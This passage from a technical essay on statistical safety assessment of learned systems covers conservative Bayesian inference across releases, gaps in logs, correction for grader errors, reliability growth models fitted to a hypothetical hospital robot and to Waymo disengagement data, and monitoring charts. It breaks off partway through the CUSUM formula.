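All of these rules assume that an engineer can trace what a change affects. Ladkin's manufacturer, for example, rewrites the faulty logging code and shows by analysis that the new code does not interfere with the unchanged code that processes the temperature readings. Retraining can alter any of a neural network's parameters, so engineers cannot assume that any part is unchanged. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) points out that engineers cannot analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail. Developers therefore have to revalidate the whole system after each retraining.

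Frequent retraining also leaves too little time to build up a new record. A supplier that retrains every three months would need about 140 robots running day and night to collect 300,000 hours on each release.

Developers can keep part of the record by putting the safety function outside the learned component, in an independent monitor that can stop the system, as Morikawa and Matsubara describe. The robot's bumper works this way, and if the supplier does not change it, its history is still a record of the same device. But as Zhao and colleagues note, changes to the learned software also change the failures that the safeguard must handle. For example, a retrained robot that takes corners faster may hit people too hard for the bumper to protect them.

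### Giving the old record partial credit

Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in the new use to be identical to the old one, not just very similar. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. A certain combination of inputs switches this mode on, but the operating history contains no such inputs because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the history.

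Hardly any record of a complex system can meet this condition. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss an operating system with about 100 million clean hours. Each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one long input, which will almost certainly never recur, and they cannot see how anybody could show that future inputs will follow the same distribution. The same goes for the robot, since no two shifts on a hospital ward are alike. An assessor who wants to use the record therefore needs a way to express doubt about whether it still applies.

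Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to two unknown failure rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The assessor again states a probability θ that the old version meets its engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on both versions' failure rates. The extension adds φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same mathematics applies when the same version moves to a new place.

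If both versions have clean records, the least favourable prior allows only three possibilities:

- Both versions are exactly at the goal. This has probability φ + θ − 1.
- Both versions just miss the claim, b. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is practically flawless, with a failure rate at the floor, p₀, but the new version just misses the claim. This has probability 1 − φ.

After m clean missions on the old version and n on the new one, the weights are

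both good: G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m + n)

both bad: B = (1 − θ)(1 − b)^(m + n)

only the new one bad: W = (1 − φ)(1 − p₀)^m (1 − b)^n

and the confidence that the new version meets the claim is G/(G + B + W). If φ is no larger than 1 − θ, that confidence is zero however long the records are.

Clean missions by the old version are evidence against the possibility that both versions are bad. They provide almost no evidence against the possibility that the old version is flawless and the new one is bad. Only missions by the new version can rule that out.

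In the self-driving example, suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough at 90% prior confidence to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If φ is 1, the two records merge and the new version needs no miles of its own. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million. If φ is 0.8, it needs around 170 million according to Zhao and colleagues, who read the figure off their curve, or about 177 million if the formula is solved directly.

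Zhao and colleagues explain that the last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch because the assessor started with a stronger belief about the old version. The assessor had a direct 90% belief that the old version met the goal, but has stated only that the new one is probably no worse. Testing the new version from scratch would need fewer miles only if the assessor had separate grounds for the same 90% belief about it. An assessor who has such grounds should add them to the calculation.

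For the robot, suppose the operator has 90% prior confidence in the old release and 95% confidence (φ) that the new one is no worse. The goal is still one hazardous failure per 10,000 missions, and the claim is still one per 1,000. After 3,000 clean missions with the old release, confidence in the claim is about 99% for the old release and 92% for the new one. The new release needs about 560 clean missions to reach 95%. Without the old record, starting from a 90% prior of its own, it would need about 830. To reach 95% with no new missions, the operator would have to raise φ to just over 97%.

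### When a longer clean record makes things worse

More clean missions on the old release reduce the testing needed for the new one, but only at first. In the table, only the length of the old record changes. The beliefs about the robot stay the same, with a floor of one failure per million missions.

| Clean missions on the old release | Confidence in the new release before it runs | Clean missions it needs for 95% |
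|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | about 1,340 |
| 1,000 | 90% | about 850 |
| 3,000 | 92% | about 560 |
| 10,000 | 86% | about 1,220 |
| 30,000 | 47% | about 3,420 |

The turning point comes at about 2,900 missions, so the hospital's record is slightly longer than ideal. No old record, however long, can bring the new release to 95% by itself at this value of φ.

Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A release exactly at its goal has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 missions without a failure, while a practically flawless one has a 99% chance. A very long failure-free record is therefore evidence that the old release was practically flawless. Under the least favourable prior, the old release is practically flawless only when the new one is bad, so the record lowers confidence in the new release.

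This result makes some sense. Before finding out how good the old release was, the operator was 95% sure that the new one would be no worse. But a nearly perfect release is much harder to match than a mediocre one. An operator who believes that the new release would match even an excellent predecessor can add that belief, which makes the worst case less severe. Without it, the stated beliefs don't rule out that the supplier has replaced an excellent release with a poor one.

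Carmakers are unlikely to run into this problem if they have good reason to trust an update. With φ at 0.99, the formula requires no new miles once the old version has driven about 93 million, and requires them again only after about 14 billion. The robot reaches that second point much sooner because its goal is so modest that a few thousand clean missions begin to suggest it performs better than the goal.

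### A change of season

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply a similar method to a car that keeps the same software and stays in the same city as winter turns to summer. They count scenarios, meaning short stretches of traffic, instead of miles. For each season, their assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

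With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, they report 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, and they estimate that those winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, since more winter driving cannot settle whether summer is worse, and its limit depends on the assessor's beliefs and on the claim.

These results come from a numerical example with inputs the researchers chose, not from driving tests. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, and I could not reconcile one of its figures with the earlier single-system formula. For 200 clean summer scenarios and 80% prior confidence, that formula gives about 83%. A guaranteed minimum that uses no winter evidence should not be higher than that, yet the paper reports 84.4%. The figure of 120 is probably best treated as a sign that old evidence can be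 worth something, but far less than its full length.

### What could justify the confidence in "no worse"

The belief behind φ has a long history in regulation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues connect it to the transport safety rule that a changed system must be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and to "substantial equivalence" in US Food and Drug Administration rules. They call the general principle "no worse than the existing system". None of these frameworks specifies how much such a judgement should count towards a claim about failure rates, so the assessor still has to find a number and defend it.

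For a change of place or season, the assessor can compare how often difficult situations arise before and after. In the seasonal example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The researchers use this difference to motivate setting φ at 90%, but they do not derive φ from it. The comparison helps only if the car fails mostly in the scenarios labelled adverse. Ordinary scenarios rise from 86% to 91% of driving, so if all the failures occur in those, the failure rate would be about 6% higher in summer. Summer may also bring situations missing from the list of scenarios, such as crowds of cyclists.

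The hospital can partly check its list of difficult situations. If emergency stops and late deliveries cluster in crowded corridors, a quieter wing is probably safer. But somebody should still walk through the new wing and look for things the old wards didn't have. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to link φ to a measure of how representative a set of scenarios is, which would make the comparison less dependent on one person's list.

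The usual evidence for a new release is a regression test. Engineers tend to fill these tests with past faults and awkward cases, so a perfect score shows that old problems have not returned but is a poor guide to how often new ones will occur. The supplier could also run the new release on the sensor recordings from all 3,000 missions, which at least have the right mix of situations. But people in a recording cannot react to what the new release does. If the old release passed a porter on the right and the new one chooses the left, the supplier cannot tell from the recording whether the porter would have stepped aside.

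A simulator can make the porter react, but only in ways its programmers thought of. It is more useful for φ than for estimating a failure rate, because φ needs only a comparison. If both releases run the same simulated missions, a simulator that makes every corridor slightly too wide will make both look better than they are, and much of the error may cancel out. The error does not cancel when the two releases depend on different things. A retrained detector that has learned to recognise people by the texture of their clothes may do badly in a simulator with crude graphics and well on the ward, or the other way round.

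The supplier's history of updates is another possible source. Under the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for developers' track records, 18 harmless updates out of 18 would justify 95% confidence that the next one will be harmless, and 98 out of 98 would justify 99%. But the supplier can count an update as harmless only if it knows the update did not raise the rate of hazardous failures. Knowing that takes thousands of missions before and after each update, which a supplier that retrains every few months will rarely have.

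## What missing detail in the logs does to a conclusion

The calculations so far have started from a count, such as 3,000 missions with no hazardous failures. Someone has to produce that count from a raw log, and their choices can change the conclusion as much as the prior does. Salako and Muhammad (2026) trace one such count from log to claim in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, and find that losing a single detail can make even a deliberately cautious analysis too optimistic.

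### From a raw log to a count

Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The main driving software proposes a manoeuvre, and the monitor either allows it or intervenes. Each decision is one trial, however many camera frames went into it. The log should hold the software version, the conditions and the inputs the monitor received, because analysts will need them to work out whether it should have intervened. They also need a rule for deciding this, fixed in advance and independent of the monitor's own score. In this example, the rule is that the monitor should intervene if the manoeuvre would break a stated safety condition.

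When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, analysts can usually see what happened next. In one of the paper's invented log entries, the car is 20.9 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor allows the manoeuvre, but the later recording shows that it should have intervened, so the entry counts as a miss.

Interventions are harder to judge, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Schwall and colleagues did this with public-road data from Waymo's cars, and also modelled how other road users might have reacted. Disengagement reports, which record human drivers taking over from the car, raise the same problem. In another of the invented entries, the monitor intervenes 22.4 metres from an object, but the reconstruction suggests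 that the manoeuvre was safe, which would make the intervention a false alarm.

Finally, the analysts keep only one slice of conditions, such as version 5.2 at city junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. They exclude an entry at 15.1 metres per second. In the example, this leaves 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. By the classical method, these four failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per 5,500 decisions, which applies only to that slice.

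Salako and Muhammad assume that the analysts judged every decision correctly. If the analysts were wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the slice would contain about five wrong judgements, more than the number of failures.

### When nobody recorded the type of failure

Suppose the log shows four failures but not which of them were misses. Using only the total seems safe because the claim is about the total failure rate, and safer still if the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

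Salako and Muhammad tested this on an assessor who is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most once in about 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a very slightly weaker claim, and then fails once. The table shows how many more correct decisions the assessor needs to see to return to 95% confidence. It also includes results from the same formulas for the hospital robot, with the goal, claim and 90% prior confidence used earlier. The robot has two types of hazardous failure, hitting someone and blocking a fire door, with a combined rate of at least one per million missions.

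| What the assessor knows after one failure | Car monitor: further correct decisions | Robot: missions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | about 10 billion | about 7,660 |
| Its type, with a minimum rate for each type | about 10 trillion | about 9,270 |
| Its type, with a minimum only for both types together | no number is enough | no number is enough |

More information makes the conclusion worse because a robot that meets its goal might block fire doors now and then but almost never hit anyone. Such a robot could easily have produced a log that records only "one failure". It almost certainly didn't produce a log that records a collision, so a collision is strong evidence that the robot being assessed doesn't meet its goal. CBI uses the least favourable possibility, which here is that a robot meeting the goal would be of this kind. If the assessor has not ruled out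 robots that meet the goal and never hit anyone, a single collision permanently reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero.

The gap is much wider for the car monitor because its clean record is so long. If the failure type is unknown, the worst case in CBI after such a record compares a good monitor that exactly meets its goal with a bad one that fails only very slightly more often, so a single failure barely favours the bad one. If the type is known, the good monitor can have the same total failure rate but fail in the observed way about 100,000 times less often, which makes the same failure strong evidence for the bad one. The robot's record is short enough that the analysis without the type already assumes a nearly flawless good robot, so knowing the type adds little.

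Most engineers believe that any robot could have a collision, so the bottom row mainly shows how much the conclusion weakens when that belief is left unstated. Salako and Muhammad suggest using records from comparable systems to support a minimum rate for each type. Pedestrian detectors, for example, keep producing both false alarms and misses. Their own minimum of one per million billion decisions is an illustration that no test could confirm, yet the figure of 10 trillion depends on it.

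If there are no failures, all four versions of the analysis agree, because there are no failure types to leave out of the log. The hospital has recorded no failures, so this problem won't affect its log until the first failure.

An assessor who has only the total can still be cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible split and reporting the lowest. Four failures can be split five ways, from no misses to four misses. For any prior, the confidence from the untyped log is a weighted average of the confidences from the splits, so it can't be below the lowest of them. Without this rule, a supplier could improve its result by deleting the failure types. CBI's guarantee doesn't prevent that, because it covers only analyses that use the same data and the same statistical model.

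### Missing miles, crashes and version numbers

Other gaps are well documented in road vehicle data. In January 2017 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that crash rates fell by nearly 40% in Tesla cars after the company introduced Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane (CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Closes Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot Crash* (2017)). *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, a replication that required a lawsuit to get the underlying data, concluded that the figure was not well-founded. It found problems with the data on the mileage at which each car received Autosteer, which determines how many miles count as before and after installation.

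Such a result doesn't require many missing miles. Suppose the hospital robot makes four emergency stops in the 1,000 missions before an update and four in the 1,000 after it. If 400 of the earlier missions are missing from the count but all four stops are included, the rate appears to fall by 40%, from 6.7 per 1,000 missions to 4, when it actually stayed the same.

Logs can also omit failures. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs in glare and other poor visibility. The investigators had nine crashes from an estimated 2.4 million cars, but that count is a minimum. Tesla told them that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and they believe this could have led to under-reporting.

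Crash counts for human drivers are also incomplete. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to police. The true totals would then be 2.5 and about 1.5 times the police counts, respectively. An analyst who corrects only one side of the comparison can make either humans or software look safer. Late reports especially distort counts for the most recent months. According to Electrek (2026), a later release of NHTSA's crash file raised the count for May by 139 crashes.

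The FSD investigation also lacked details about a software update. In June 2024 Tesla began updating the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so it couldn't compare crashes or miles driven before and after the update. Outsiders can do even less, because the version field for Tesla's cars is hidden in the public crash file. Electrek notes that readers therefore can't separate crashes under FSD from those under Autopilot, Tesla's older system.

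### Keeping only some of the records

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of 956 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, the crash was unrelated to the investigation, or there was too little data to tell. Excluding crashes that another driver caused is reasonable, but crashes with too little data may well have involved Autopilot. If violent crashes tend to destroy the recording equipment, the crashes with missing data will be among the worst. NHTSA's summary gives only the combined total, so readers cannot tell how many crashes were excluded for lack of data.

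Selective records are much less of a problem when the operator knows each record's chance of being kept. Suppose the hospital keeps video of all 60 missions with an emergency stop and a random one in 100 of the other 2,940. Missions with an emergency stop make up about two thirds of the stored videos. If each of the 29 or so ordinary videos counts as 100 missions, the share falls to about 2%, which matches the share among all 3,000 missions.

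*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest samples content every day to estimate how much of it violates policy. The sample favours items that many people saw and that separate software rates as risky, and the analysis then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. For the same amount of labelling, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. But weighting cannot correct for records that the operator always deletes, so every item needs some chance of selection.

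### Graders that make mistakes

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. But when the behaviour is rare, even a very accurate labeller can produce a badly wrong count.

Suppose a chatbot behaves harmfully in 10 of 100,000 conversations. A grader catches all ten but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100. It flags about 110 in total, so a rate calculated from that count would be about eleven times the true one.

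Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let r be the share of real cases that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate is then r × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate), which rearranges to

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

With a flagged rate of 0.11%, f of 0.1% and r of 100%, the corrected rate is 0.01%, or 10 conversations in 100,000.

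The correction works here only because the example supplies f exactly. Even then, chance alone could put the number of false alarms between about 80 and 120, and the corrected count between below zero and about 30. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same formula and sets negative results to zero, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that the behaviour is absent. In practice, people have to estimate f by checking the grader's work. To estimate it to within 0.01 percentage points, the size of the rate being measured, they would need to label about 380,000 harmless conversations.

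Having people read the 110 flagged conversations takes far less work. If they judge correctly, this removes the false alarms, and the only remaining error comes from cases the grader missed. If the grader catches 80% of real cases, the readers will find about eight, and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimated total of ten. Estimating the 80% requires a separate set of known cases, because a random sample of unflagged conversations would almost never contain a missed case.

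A grader that misses most cases causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns in AI agents that carry out transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a rate from zero flags. If the hospital's video review also caught only one hazardous failure in five, 3,000 missions without a flagged failure would support a limit of one hazardous failure per 200 missions, not one per 1,000.

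Error rates can also differ between easy and hard cases. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure them on a random part of the same daily sample, with people checking the labels. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the false-alarm rate is about nine tenths of the measured rate. They also keep the grader's model version fixed where they can, since an update to the grader can look like a change in the content. Human labels are imperfect too, and Dobi and colleagues found measurable differences between one reviewer's labels and the majority vote of three.

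### What NIST found about monitoring

Carmakers and large platforms at least keep extensive records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a 2026 report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, covers how organisations monitor AI systems more generally. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on people.

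Participants widely agreed that deployed systems need monitoring, but they lacked trusted standards for doing it. The correct answers needed to judge live outputs often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Systems that run across many servers produce fragmented logs. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't see inside the models, so nobody has a complete record.

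Failure reporting is also patchy. Attendees were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and saw little incentive to report incidents. Each public incident database has its own inclusion criteria, and one attendee complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Another warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which would make user feedback selective too.

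Rao and colleagues collected opinions and passages from papers but did not measure how often each gap occurs or how much it distorts a failure rate, so their report is more useful as a checklist of what may be missing from a log than as evidence that any particular log is bad.

More detailed logs can expose private information. Timestamps and descriptions of activity may identify a user even without a name. Video of every robot mission would let the hospital recheck its failure count, but it would also show patients in their beds. The hospital could delete the video after staff have judged each mission, but then nobody could judge the old missions again if the definition of a hazardous failure changed.

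## Measuring and projecting trends in failure rates

The calculations so far have assumed that a failure rate is constant, or changes once when a new release arrives. But a supplier who is still developing a system repeatedly fixes the causes of failures and tests it again. If the fixes work, an average over the whole record understates how reliable the latest version is. Statisticians can estimate the trend and extend it, but only if there are failures to count, so these methods mostly apply to ordinary failures.

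### From Duane's plots to the power law

A reliability growth model describes how the failure rate falls as engineers find and fix faults. The first came from J. T. Duane, who studied test programmes for aircraft accessories in 1964. At each failure, he calculated the average time between failures so far by dividing the total test time by the number of failures. According to NIST's *Duane plots*, these averages lay close to a straight line when he plotted them against test time on logarithmic axes. Engineers in many industries have since found the same pattern.

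Suppose the supplier tests a prototype of the hospital robot for 1,000 hours. It breaks down at 20, 60, 150, 320 and 600 hours, and engineers repair the cause each time. Duane's averages are 20, 30, 50, 80 and 120 hours, which do lie near a straight line on logarithmic axes. Such a line means that the expected number of failures by time t is a power of t:

M(t) = a·t^b

The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve:

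m(t) = a·b·t^(b − 1)

The failure rate falls if b is below 1, stays constant if b equals 1 and rises if b is above 1. Crow turned Duane's line into a full probability model in 1974, and AMSAA, a US Army analysis agency, popularised it. Engineers call it the power-law model or the Crow-AMSAA model.

To estimate b, the supplier divides the number of failures, r, by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ), where T is the length of the test and tᵢ is the time of each failure. For the prototype the sum is 3.91 + 2.81 + 1.90 + 1.14 + 0.51 = 10.27, so b is 5/10.27, or 0.49. The current mean time between failures is T/(r·b), or about 411 hours. The plain average is only 200 hours, because it gives the early failures as much weight as the long period without failures at the end.

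If the robot's failure rate were constant, its failures would be bunched this early only about 2.5% of the time, so the repairs probably helped, but five failures are too few to tell precisely how much. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* recommends replacing r with r − 1 in the estimate of b to remove a bias. That lowers b to 0.39 and raises the current mean time between failures to about 514 hours, with an 80% confidence interval from 184 to 1,162 hours, which includes the plain average of 200 hours.

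If repairs continue at the same pace, the uncorrected model projects two more failures in the next 1,000 hours, with the mean time between failures reaching about 587 hours by the end of that period. If the supplier stops changing the robot, the projected mean time between failures stays at 411 hours.

Both projections assume that the repairs are the only change. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US Department of Defense uses these models, gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold and then test in the heat. Its reliability may appear to fall even though it has fewer faults. Laboratory tests can also give much longer times between failures than later field tests. A more basic flaw is that the model assumes reliability improves smoothly during testing, even while nobody is changing the system, whereas real improvement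 comes in steps, when engineers install fixes.

### How far the models disagree

Software engineers have their own growth models. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each failure leads to a repair that cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, so early repairs remove more failures than late ones. The expected number of failures by time t is

Λ(t) = (1/θ₁)·ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t)

and the failure rate is

λ(t) = θ₂/(1 + θ₁θ₂t)

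where θ₂ is the rate at the start and θ₁ determines how much each repair helps. The rate never reaches zero, so the software always has more failures to come. The Goel-Okumoto model makes the opposite assumption, that the software starts with a limited number of faults and engineers can eventually remove them all.

All three models can be fitted to the prototype's five failures by choosing the parameters that make those failures most probable.

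| Model | Mean time between failures at hour 1,000 | Expected failures in the next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | about 411 hours | 2.0 |
| Musa-Okumoto | about 670 hours | 1.1 |
| Goel-Okumoto | about 2,740 hours | 0.09 |

The record is weak evidence for choosing between the models, because the five failures are only about twice as probable under the best-fitting model as under the worst. A supplier who wanted a favorable estimate could pick Goel-Okumoto and claim that the robot was nearly finished. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) considers nine such models and notes that they may give unreasonable results if the failures show no downward trend.

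### A bad update the projection misses

Suppose the supplier installs an update at hour 1,000 that makes the prototype break down every 50 hours on average. The power-law estimate stays at 411 hours because the failure record hasn't changed. The prototype has a 45% chance of running for the next 40 hours without a failure, and if it does, that failure-free time raises the estimate to about 436 hours.

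If the robot then breaks down at hour 1,040, the estimate falls to about 302 hours, still six times the true figure. Two more breakdowns, at 1,090 and 1,140 hours, lower it only to about 197, because the model fits one smooth curve through good and bad versions alike. An analyst who knew the date of the update could start a new count there and find three failures in 140 hours, or one every 47. The version field in the log is more useful here than a better growth model, but even a new count would not show the problem until the first failure.

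Zhao and colleagues' main objection to using such forecasts for safety is that the trend describes only earlier versions of a system, while a person deciding whether to let it into service needs to know about the version that is about to run. A forecasting model may have been accurate through fifty updates and still be badly wrong about the fifty-first.

### Scoring a forecast and correcting it

Analysts can check how well a model has forecast so far by fitting it to the early part of a record, projecting the rest and comparing the projection with what happened. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) uses the relative error, which is the projected number of failures minus the actual number, divided by the actual number. A power law fitted to the prototype's first 200 hours projects 10.7 failures by hour 1,000. There were five, so the relative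 error is +114%. A fit to the first 400 hours projects 7.3, an error of +46%.

A finer method scores every forecast of the time to the next failure. Before each failure, the model gives a probability for every possible waiting time. After the failure, the analyst records u, the probability the model had given to a wait no longer than the actual one. For example, with a constant failure rate of one per 411 hours, the probability of a failure within 50 hours is 11%, so a failure after exactly 50 hours gives a u of 0.11. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low values mean that failures arrive sooner than forecast and the model is too optimistic. A u-plot shows this as a curve that departs from the diagonal.

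Once analysts know a model's bias, they can correct for it, which they call recalibration. Suppose that for each past wait, the model gave a time by which the wait had a 10% chance of ending, but 30% of the waits ended by then. In the next forecast, the analyst replaces the 10% with 30% and corrects every other probability the same way. The correction works only while the bias stays the same, so it doesn't help when a bad update changes the bias.

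A model can be unbiased on average and still forecast poorly, so analysts also compare models directly. After each failure, they divide the probability density one model gave to the actual waiting time by the density the other gave. They multiply these ratios over the whole record, and a product that keeps growing favours the first model. If the prototype's next breakdown came after 200 hours, the ratio would favour a constant rate of one failure per 411 hours over one per 2,740 hours by a factor of about 4.4.

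### Fifty-one months of Waymo disengagements

Road tests of self-driving cars produce a long enough record for this kind of scoring. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements, moments when the human supervisor or the system itself ends automated driving. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, the paper used each model to forecast the median number of miles to the next one.

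The models gave different forecasts, and most were systematically biased. Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic, as it probably is for the robot, while two models by Littlewood and co-workers were somewhat pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. Recalibration brought most of the forecasts closer together and drastically reduced the bias of most models, although it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models gave roughly similar forecasts, with a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. These forecasts were better than Goel-Okumoto's.

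The researchers plotted the models' accuracy but gave no overall error figure, so it is hard to say how wrong a typical forecast was. Another weakness is that the distances between disengagements within a month are simulated. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random along that month's miles, and repeated this to check that the results didn't depend on one random draw. The scores mostly show how well the models followed changes from month to month, and are much less informative about whether disengagements cluster on a particular day or road.

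### Later analyses of the California record

From December 2017, the reports gave exact dates. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used the following two years of data from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, which had all tested extensively. They adjusted for how far each car drove every month and compared three growth models against a flexible curve that assumes no particular shape.

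No single growth model fitted all four companies best. The Gompertz model, whose cumulative failure count follows an S-shaped curve, fitted Waymo and Cruise best, although for Waymo it was only negligibly better than Musa-Okumoto. The Weibull model fitted Pony AI best. Musa-Okumoto fitted Zoox best, but only with θ₁ at zero, which means no improvement. Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. Waymo's rate fell from near 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05, and Cruise's from 0.2 to about 0.05. Pony AI's rate fell the most, from 10 to about 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

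In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) fitted a simpler model to the same two years of data, assuming that each company's rate changes by a constant percentage every month. They also allowed for overdispersion, meaning that monthly counts vary more than independent random events would. Waymo's counts had about twice the expected variance and Pony AI's three times, perhaps because routes or fleets changed. The table combines the two studies, with 95% ranges calculated from Pan and colleagues' standard errors.

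| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo's apparent improvement is no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimated change in its disengagement rate over 24 months ranges from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress. Waymo's cars may still have improved, and the rate may not have changed by a constant percentage each month. But although Waymo had by far the most miles of any company, its disengagements were too few and too unevenly spread to establish whether its rate fell.

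### Why a falling disengagement rate is weak evidence of safety

Even a clear downward trend in disengagements might not mean that the car is failing less often, because disengagements also depend on the supervisor. Zhao and colleagues point out that nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and that some dangerous moments go unnoticed. Drivers' behavior also changes as the software improves, since a supervisor who hasn't had to intervene for weeks is likely to pay less attention and trust the car more.

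A hypothetical example shows how misleading a count of disengagements can be. In a million miles, a car gets into 100 dangerous situations. Its supervisor takes over in 90 of them and another 60 times unnecessarily, for a total of 150 disengagements. After an update, the car gets into 80 dangerous situations over the same distance, but the supervisor has become less vigilant and takes over in 60 of them, plus 20 times unnecessarily. Disengagements have fallen by 47%, to 80, while dangerous situations have fallen by 20% and the number the supervisor missed has doubled from 10 to 20.

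A company that regulators or journalists judge by its disengagement rate has an incentive to lower that rate, which it can do by telling its drivers to intervene less. Zhao and colleagues consider it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to read the rate as an indicator of safety.

Their other objection is that a falling trend doesn't mean that each update is an improvement, which would be true even if every disengagement were recorded perfectly. They suggest that trend forecasts could support a safety claim if someone could show that every update makes hazardous failures rarer. They know of no argument that shows this and think one may be infeasible, though restricting how developers retrain the system might help.

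The forecasts are still useful for planning road tests. A team needs to know roughly how many disengagements to expect so that it can schedule cars, drivers and engineers to analyse the results. At a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles, a team that wants 50 more disengagements to study should plan for a little over half a million miles. A 20% error in that figure would be inconvenient but probably wouldn't hurt anyone. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the California records to develop methods for deciding how much testing to do.

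Zhao and colleagues also accept that a forecast could supply the prior for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). An assessor would first have to remove needless interventions from the log and add the dangerous moments that the driver missed. Forecasts made with 99% confidence would also have to be right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked. Waymo's 528 disengagements would be enough for a rough check, but the robot's five breakdowns would not. About five of the Waymo forecasts should fail if the 99% is right, and about 26 if it is really 95%.

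### Watching a fielded system for change

Once a system is in service, its operator often just wants to know whether something has changed since last month. The oldest tool for this is the control chart. The operator works out the normal range of a count while the system is running well, and investigates when a new count falls outside it.

Suppose the hospital's robot makes 250 missions a month, with five emergency stops on average. If stops occur independently, their standard deviation is the square root of five, or about 2.2. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, here 11.7, so a month with 12 or more stops raises an alarm. If the robot hasn't changed, a false alarm will occur about once in 15 years. If the average doubles to ten stops a month, the alarm comes after about three months. If it rises by half, to 7.5, the alarm takes about 13 months, because it depends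 on a single month's count, which will usually still be below 12.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries the evidence forward from month to month. The operator starts with S₀ = 0 and updates it with each month's count, xₜ:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)
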